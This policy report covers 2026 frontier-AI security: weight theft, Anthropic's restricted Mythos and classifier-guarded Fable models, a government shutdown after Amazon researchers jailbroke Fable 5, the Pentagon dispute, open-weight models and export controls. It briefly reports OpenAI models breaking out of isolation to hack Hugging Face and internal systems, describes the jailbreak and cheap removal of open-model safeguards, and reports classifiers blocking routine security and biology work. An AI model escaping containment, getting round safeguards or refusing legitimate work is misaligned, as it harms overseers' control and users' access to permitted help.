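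The best-documented thefts are of designs and know-how, not model weights. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message system and took details about the company's technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

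Thefts like Ding's are hard to prevent because employees have legitimate access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, describes 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware. It defines five levels of security and judges that the highest, which should withstand the most capable states, would take years of further investment. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025, it said they were not designed to stop a state that specifically targeted it. Companies have improved their security since then, but attackers also have better tools. Hansen described a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models also compromised part of its internal research systems. A foreign intelligence service with a similarly skilled model might be able to break into such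 systems from outside.

As one of its protections, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, this can make stealing them slow. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes) would take 23 minutes at a gigabyte a second but 16 days at a megabyte a second, which gives the defenders far more time to notice.

Lohn wanted the government to set specific security rules for AI developers because state laws in California and New York contain only general requirements. He also argued that Congress should require companies to prove they can protect their technology before they receive more public support.

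If a theft succeeds, nobody can undo it. The company still has its own copy of the weights, so it may not notice the theft for months. The stolen copy runs without contacting the company, so the company cannot switch it off. A court order has no effect in a country that ignores it, and a thief who agreed to delete the weights could keep another copy. The United States could try to deny the thief the chips needed to run the model for many users. Otherwise, it could only wait for newer models to make the stolen one less valuable, and a model that can break into systems with unrepaired security flaws stays dangerous as long as those systems are in use.

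## Limits on who may use a model and for what

A developer that keeps its weights secure can still decide who uses its model and for what. Anthropic made that decision alone when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two newer models, then decided which customers could regain access to one of them first. Meanwhile the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems because Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use.

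### How Anthropic restricts its strongest models

Anthropic offers its most capable models in two versions. Organisations it has vetted get Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, and everyone else gets Fable, which blocks risky requests.

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is reasonable while the defensive tool is scarce, but it leaves out nearly everyone who needs one. About 200 firms had access to Mythos that month, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

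In August Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5 through existing security products, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it opened applications for three tiers of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
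| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual has to show government-issued identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. It also has to prove that it does red-team work, for example with a testing accreditation. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together, so officials now regularly help decide who gets the least restricted version.

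Approved users still may not use Claude for extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data. They also need separate approval to use it in serving their own customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those customers prompt the model themselves. Without that rule, one approved company could resell access to thousands of people Anthropic had never checked. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees users breaking its policies.

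Cost is much less of a barrier than it was in April. Mythos 5.2, the current version, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic still limits it to vetted organisations (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Fable 5, the version for everyone else, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's output. If a classifier detects a request related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

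A classifier often cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker, because both may ask the model to find flaws in a program. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. The company called this a safety margin and made it wider than for any earlier model. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including ordinary ones.

The classifiers held up well in tests before the launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and found none, but the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

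Anthropic reported that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average covers all users, most of whom never ask about hacking or viruses. Someone who works in security could trigger them throughout the workday. Rob T. Lee, the head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 switched to the older model for his routine work on incident response and forensics. These were only his first tests, but the results fit Anthropic's account of how it had set the classifiers.

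In September Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company attributed the expected drop to better safeguards. If that is right, Fable 5 had been blocking a lot of harmless work for three months.

### The shutdown of June 2026

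Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy called Bessent the same day and added that other developers' models worried him too, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026).

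On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including its American customers.

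Officials described the order as a last resort after they had spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were among those who had tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The officials had come to doubt the company's assurances about its safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another senior official, who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

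Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a misunderstanding about a minor flaw. The company complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed turned up a few simple flaws that were already known.

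The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that the government had given no sign before Friday that it considered Fable 5 a security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent much of the 24 hours talking among themselves.

Anthropic later gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail Anthropic's first statement left out. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write such code too, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

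This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not unlocked anything new. If a foreign hacker could get the same help from a Chinese model, shutting off Fable 5 did not keep that help from anyone. But the tests covered only the tasks in the report. On that Friday, officials had to judge whether a trick that worked on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and Anthropic's later results do not fully settle that question. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, with a lot of money at stake. It reported that the government's testers at CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

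*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned first because the government knew who would be using it. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

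Before that, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic announced four commitments to the government as well:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests.
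- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It would assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

These commitments give the government more information and time, but no formal veto. Wingrove and Metz reported on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials.

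Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same, but probably high on the third, since the request was simple. Officials and companies could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model if they weighted the criteria differently.

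The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. The week Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. The government had shut down Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request much like an order.

### The law behind the order

The government has not published the order or its legal basis. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department's role suggests that the order rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses.

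The act lets the department tell a company in a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world and two products that had faced no export restrictions before. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

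The order treated use by foreigners inside the United States as a deemed export, which was very hard to comply with because many companies had built Claude into their own software. If a bank's coding tool automatically passed requests to Fable 5, an Indian engineer in the bank's New York office could have caused a violation without knowing which model the tool was using. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every such connection and identify which employees had access to it.

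The order's legal basis looks weak in several places. The letters that Just Security describes concern weapons of mass destruction, while the public dispute was about software flaws. Mythos-class models can also help with dangerous biology, which would fit the law better, but Amazon's report was not about that.

It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Its customers received only answers, and BIS still advised at the time that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A court might still decide that answers about software flaws are controlled technology, but the order lasted only 18 days, too short to settle the question.

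The letter was private, so other developers could not learn much from it about what would get their own models withdrawn. Anthropic pointed out that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all of them would halt nearly all new releases. Attackers could have learned the technique from a detailed public explanation, but the government could have published its standard without describing the jailbreak. Because it didn't, some people suspected that it was punishing Anthropic over the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

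When BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November, it also removed 4E091, the one export category written for model weights, as Morrison Foerster noted. BIS was not enforcing the rule, so this changed little in practice. But to restrict another model, the Commerce Department will have to write a new rule or send another letter.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon thought Anthropic's contract terms were too strict, even though the Commerce Department considered the company's safeguards too weak. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later court opinion.

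In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

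Under an "any lawful use" term, Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do with a model, and a supplier cannot add its own. This is appealing on democratic grounds because nobody elected Anthropic. But the law may not yet cover uses AI has only just made practical, such as combining scattered records on millions of Americans. The supplier's terms might then be the only limit, and the department would be the first to decide what counts as lawful.

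Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) explained that one designation rested on section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, which covers government purchasing, and the other on section 3252 of title 10, which covers the armed forces. The courts reached opposite results:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
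|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation in March | Refused in April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Found the designation unlawful in August | Upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September |

The San Francisco judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, violating its right to free speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that officials really saw the company as a saboteur. They had been close to a new contract with Anthropic just after acting against it, and were still discussing work with it on Mythos.

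The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the military's judgement. When it refused to suspend the designation, it weighed the harm to Anthropic, "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (as reported by MeriTalk), against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "had ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a security risk under the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

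On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

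For now, the surviving designation bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the restrictions as covering contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, so an aircraft maker could still use Claude to design a passenger jet.

Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon could refuse to use Claude and bar its contractors from using it on military systems. But Anthropic's limits apply only to its own models. The Pentagon was already looking for other suppliers, and if one with an equally good model accepts "any lawful use," the military can do what Anthropic tried to prevent. The Pentagon's position is weaker if no other model is as good, which may be why officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos.

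### What could replace one-off orders

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework for early access to models and a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software flaws. CyberScoop called the order "scaled-back". Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used compulsory measures with Fable 5.

A review before release would probably not have prevented the June shutdown. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its launch, and Amazon's researchers still found their technique within days. More people try to break a model once it is on sale, so officials will keep learning of new jailbreaks after they have approved a release. The framework's 30 days of early access do not settle when officials may order a model withdrawn after its release.

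The next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. Audits could help officials judge whether to trust a company's assurances, which was part of the problem in June. But the accord sets no penalty for breaking a commitment and gives the government no new power to stop a release.

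Congress could provide that power. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how early and how deeply the government would be involved:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
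- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of these is law, and supporters will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is longer than most estimates of China's lag, so Chinese developers might have models as capable as today's American ones before the new regulator was fully working.

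### Concentrated power and the case for a statute

Some critics think the government and companies should put less effort into restricting access. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions put a few companies and agencies in charge of a technology that everyone will depend on, and distract from the harder work of repairing vulnerable systems. The administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget while tightening its control over the models that find flaws in such systems. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by some months, so a restriction can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

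The last point is a better argument against permanent restrictions than against temporary ones. A six-month delay helps a lot if software makers use it to fix the worst flaws in their products, and the Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Officials can also limit access and pay for repairs at the same time, since Glasswing exists to give defenders a head start.

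The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic can refuse one security firm access to Mythos and grant it to a competitor. The Commerce Department can shut down a company's best product without publishing a reason. Officials can use that power to protect banks from hackers, but also to punish a company that has annoyed them. The San Francisco judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute, so suspicion about the June order is reasonable, although nobody has shown that the two were connected.

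Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would favor large companies over small ones, because large companies can more easily afford the testing and paperwork. A licensing office would also concentrate power, since the same few officials could still decide which companies may release which models.

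Still, a statute could make that power easier to challenge. It could define which models it covers and what evidence justifies an order, so a company could show a judge that officials had misapplied the standard or singled the company out. The main drawback is delay, since a hearing that took months would be useless if a jailbreak did let criminals use a Mythos-class model.

Congress could address this by letting officials act within a day, as they did in June, but requiring them to give the company written reasons within a week and allowing a judge to review those reasons. When Anthropic had to defend Fable 5, it was working from verbal evidence and a report that it only believed to be the basis of the order.

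## Open-weight models, exports and influence abroad

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because every copy ran on computers that it or its cloud partners operated. Moonshot cannot do the same with Kimi K3, because neither it nor any government can take back the copies people have made of the published weights.

That summer the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models but backed off. It has instead encouraged American companies to publish rival models and to sell chips, cloud services and models abroad. Countries that depend on American technology have a reason to listen to Washington, but their dependence often isn't enough to let Washington decide how they use it.

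### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported jointly that removing one leading Chinese model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Building such a model costs far more. Cunningham estimated that pre-training Kimi K3 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, that would take about 14 million chip-hours and cost $35 million, roughly 10,000 times as much as removing the safeguards.

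The model in the committees' example came from Zhipu, which develops the GLM series. In September, an American frontier developer reported that the model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. That developer may have a commercial interest in the comparison, and the Commerce Department's testers supported only the narrower claim that no open-weight model had been better at hacking. If the comparison is right, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview kept this ability scarce for about five months.

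Copies are also hard to trace, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. A programmer who chose an American tool could therefore be using a Chinese model without knowing it.

The largest open models need data-centre chips, most of them American, so Washington and the cloud companies can limit how widely people use the models. The need for chips is a serious obstacle for a company with millions of users. But it is a small one for a criminal group that wants a single copy of K3, because renting the 18 H100s needed to hold it would cost only $45 an hour, at $2.50 per chip.

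The November rule on renting chips does not close this gap, because it depends on who the customer is, not on which model they run. It also has no effect on smaller open models, which run on an office computer.

### The July letter

On 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced K3, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

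The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that open models are worth having because start-ups can build on them cheaply, customers can keep their data and avoid being locked into one supplier, and many researchers can look for faults. They also wrote that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers will use.

Dario Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried more that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States has, perhaps in secret, which a ban would not prevent either. He wanted stricter chip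 controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have a reasonable case in software, since a company that finds a flaw in its own program can often repair it. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. It would be odd to settle both cases with one rule, and a government could treat them separately by testing models for each danger.

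But American tests do not bind a developer in Hangzhou. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include Beijing. As a partial substitute, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring any model to pass safety tests before companies can offer it on the American market. That would influence developers who want American customers, but it would not stop someone from downloading a model that had failed.

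Both camps had money at stake. Free models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes *New York Times* reporting. The *Times* also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei's denial is consistent with that report, since he openly wants action against Chinese developers' access to chips and their use of distillation. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models as a category.

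### What the administration decided

In 2025, officials who wanted to restrict Chinese models drafted supply-chain rules and considered an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted them. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked every proposal, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

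After K3 appeared, the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries debated stronger measures. The administration turned to making American models more competitive after an outcry from Silicon Valley. By November it was considering only whether to make US firms disclose their use of Chinese AI, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The main exception is the Pentagon, which already has a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes that ban, and Zhou describes two bills that would go further.

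| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | Bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and other covered Chinese companies, with waivers | Law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Would extend the ban to more developers and to models derived from theirs | Pending in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would bar all federal agencies from Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced 1 October |
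| Disclosure rule | Would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Sanctions, or a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese open-model developers | Would cut the developers off from American business | Shelved in summer 2026 |

The August framework for early access to new models also expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

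The government loses little information by leaving open models out of the framework. CAISI did not need Moonshot's permission to test K3, and it published results within days of the launch. But testers can download an open model only when everyone else can, so a bad result cannot delay the release.

A blacklisting might have frightened American customers, but it would not have recalled the weights they had already downloaded either. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released the model that worried the House committees. The ban on derived models in section 1651 would also be hard to enforce. A supplier could fine-tune Qwen, call it a new model and deny the connection. To prove the connection, officials would need much the same evidence that has proved contentious in distillation cases.

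### How much people use Chinese models

Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, the most of any model family (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and many look for low prices, so its rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

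Figures from individual companies are more informative. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work nevertheless "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending data would not include their use of these models. A federal website also used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

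The House committees compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The models can also be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. The comparison is weaker on Beijing's leverage, because Airbnb runs its copies on American servers and Alibaba cannot switch them off.

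Chinese developers would gain leverage through later versions of their models. A company that has built its products around Qwen will want the next version, and Chinese developers have begun to require some large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. A user who refuses the terms can keep the old model while competitors move on to better ones. CNAS (2026) adds that a widely used model can spread Chinese Communist Party ideology and security flaws without further action from Beijing. A model's owner can test for these problems, though no test finds every hidden behaviour.

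### American open models

The administration wants to give companies an American model to download instead. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios rejected export controls on open-weight models, and a year later the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). American open models include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Beam, which the start-up Reflection AI released in October. Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. But in November the House committees concluded that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

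Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If that cost ratio holds for each task, a company could try Ergo first, send only the failures to Opus, and pay about 45% of what Opus alone would cost. This saves money only if the company can check answers cheaply, as it often can with code. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Ergo on two coding tests, so Amazon has narrowed the gap with Chinese open models but not closed it.

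An American open model does not restore control over how AI is used, because Amazon cannot choose who downloads Ergo. But it does mean that fewer companies depend on Chinese developers for their next upgrade and more people build on software designed for American chips.

### Selling chips, cloud services and models together

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, aims to tie other countries more closely to American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can support its chosen packages with loans and diplomacy. A foreign health service that bought such a package would train its staff and write its software around it, so switching would be expensive. The US government could also have the hosted parts shut off within a day.

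Large chip deals carry their own terms. Under a May 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. That November, the Commerce Department cleared sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip had only the B200's 36,000 TPP, the full allotment would give each company over 100 times the capacity at which the new rule on renting to Chinese companies applies.

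The reporting and security requirements matter much more for control over use than investment in the United States, which does not help American officials find out who is using the chips in Abu Dhabi. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (Alper and Nellis, 2026) reported that in March 2026 officials were drafting broader rules that could require foreign firms to invest in the United States in return for chips. Such terms also work against the export programme, because each new condition makes American technology less attractive to buy.

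In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership covering the supply chain behind these exports. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to join, and the Emirates, Qatar and India followed. The members agreed to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips and data centres, so that no hostile country could cut off something they all need. The partnership could help the United States close gaps in its chip controls, since Singapore is one of the places smugglers have used. But it rests on a political declaration and does not oblige its members to enforce American export rules.

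### After Fable 5 disappeared

The June order against Anthropic covered every foreign national, including citizens of countries in the Pax Silica partnership. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the partnership, was still defending the curbs six weeks later. He described them as brief and meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

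A foreign bank could conclude from the episode that a hosted American model can become unavailable within hours, without explanation. Switching to another American developer would offer limited protection, because OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the administration's request two weeks later. A model on the bank's own servers keeps working whatever the US government orders. Willison saw the July letter partly as a response to what had happened to Fable 5.

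It is much less clear that customers left because of the shutdown. Start-ups in Europe are moving to DeepSeek, Qwen and K3, according to CEPA, but so are American start-ups, which the order did not target. Qwen already had 100,000 derivatives three months before the shutdown, and companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models mainly for their price and flexibility. The shutdown probably strengthened an existing trend. A lasting fall in foreign use of Claude after 1 July, without a similar fall among American customers, would be better evidence that the shutdown drove customers away.

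Another cut-off would do more damage, especially a long one. Customers can treat a single interruption as a mistake, but after a second they would have to plan for more. They could switch to Chinese models, but a French company could also use one from Mistral, and a government could train its own smaller model. In most cases they would still run these on Nvidia chips, so they would still depend on the United States. But Washington can cut off access to an American model in a day, while cutting off chips would take years to have much effect.

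### China's own controls

Foreign customers also have to consider what Beijing might withhold. In July it was apparently considering limits on exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

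The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access through a website, app or API. Alibaba could therefore serve a Brazilian company from China without a licence, but would need one to install the same model in a Brazilian data centre. Serving the model from China keeps both the weights and the power to withdraw access there. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

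Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Beijing loses little by exempting it, because it could not recall Kimi K3 anyway. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which could still let officials block a release. The United States dropped its export category for model weights in November, so Beijing may soon have a clearer legal power than Washington to stop a developer from publishing a model. If Beijing used that power on the strongest models, American officials would have fewer dangerous open models to worry about, and companies that had built on Chinese models would be left with ageing versions.

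Beijing has also asserted control over AI companies that leave China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to unwind the deal. Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American buyer now have to assume that they will need Beijing's approval even if they move abroad. But unwinding the deal does not remove the knowledge of Manus's technology that Meta's engineers gained in the meantime.

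## What the spread of advanced AI does to cybersecurity

Since November 2026, anyone has been able to download a Chinese model that attacks simulated company networks about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Before that, Anthropic and its partners had about seven months to repair software while few others had a comparable tool. They used that time well on some products, such as the Firefox browser, but in September most of the flaws Anthropic had found still had no confirmed fix.

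### How a flaw leads to a repair or an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do things its makers never intended. A defender who finds one reports it to the program's maintainers, who write a correction, test it and release it as a patch. Every user then has to install the patch. An attacker who finds the same mistake writes an exploit, a program that uses the mistake to break in.

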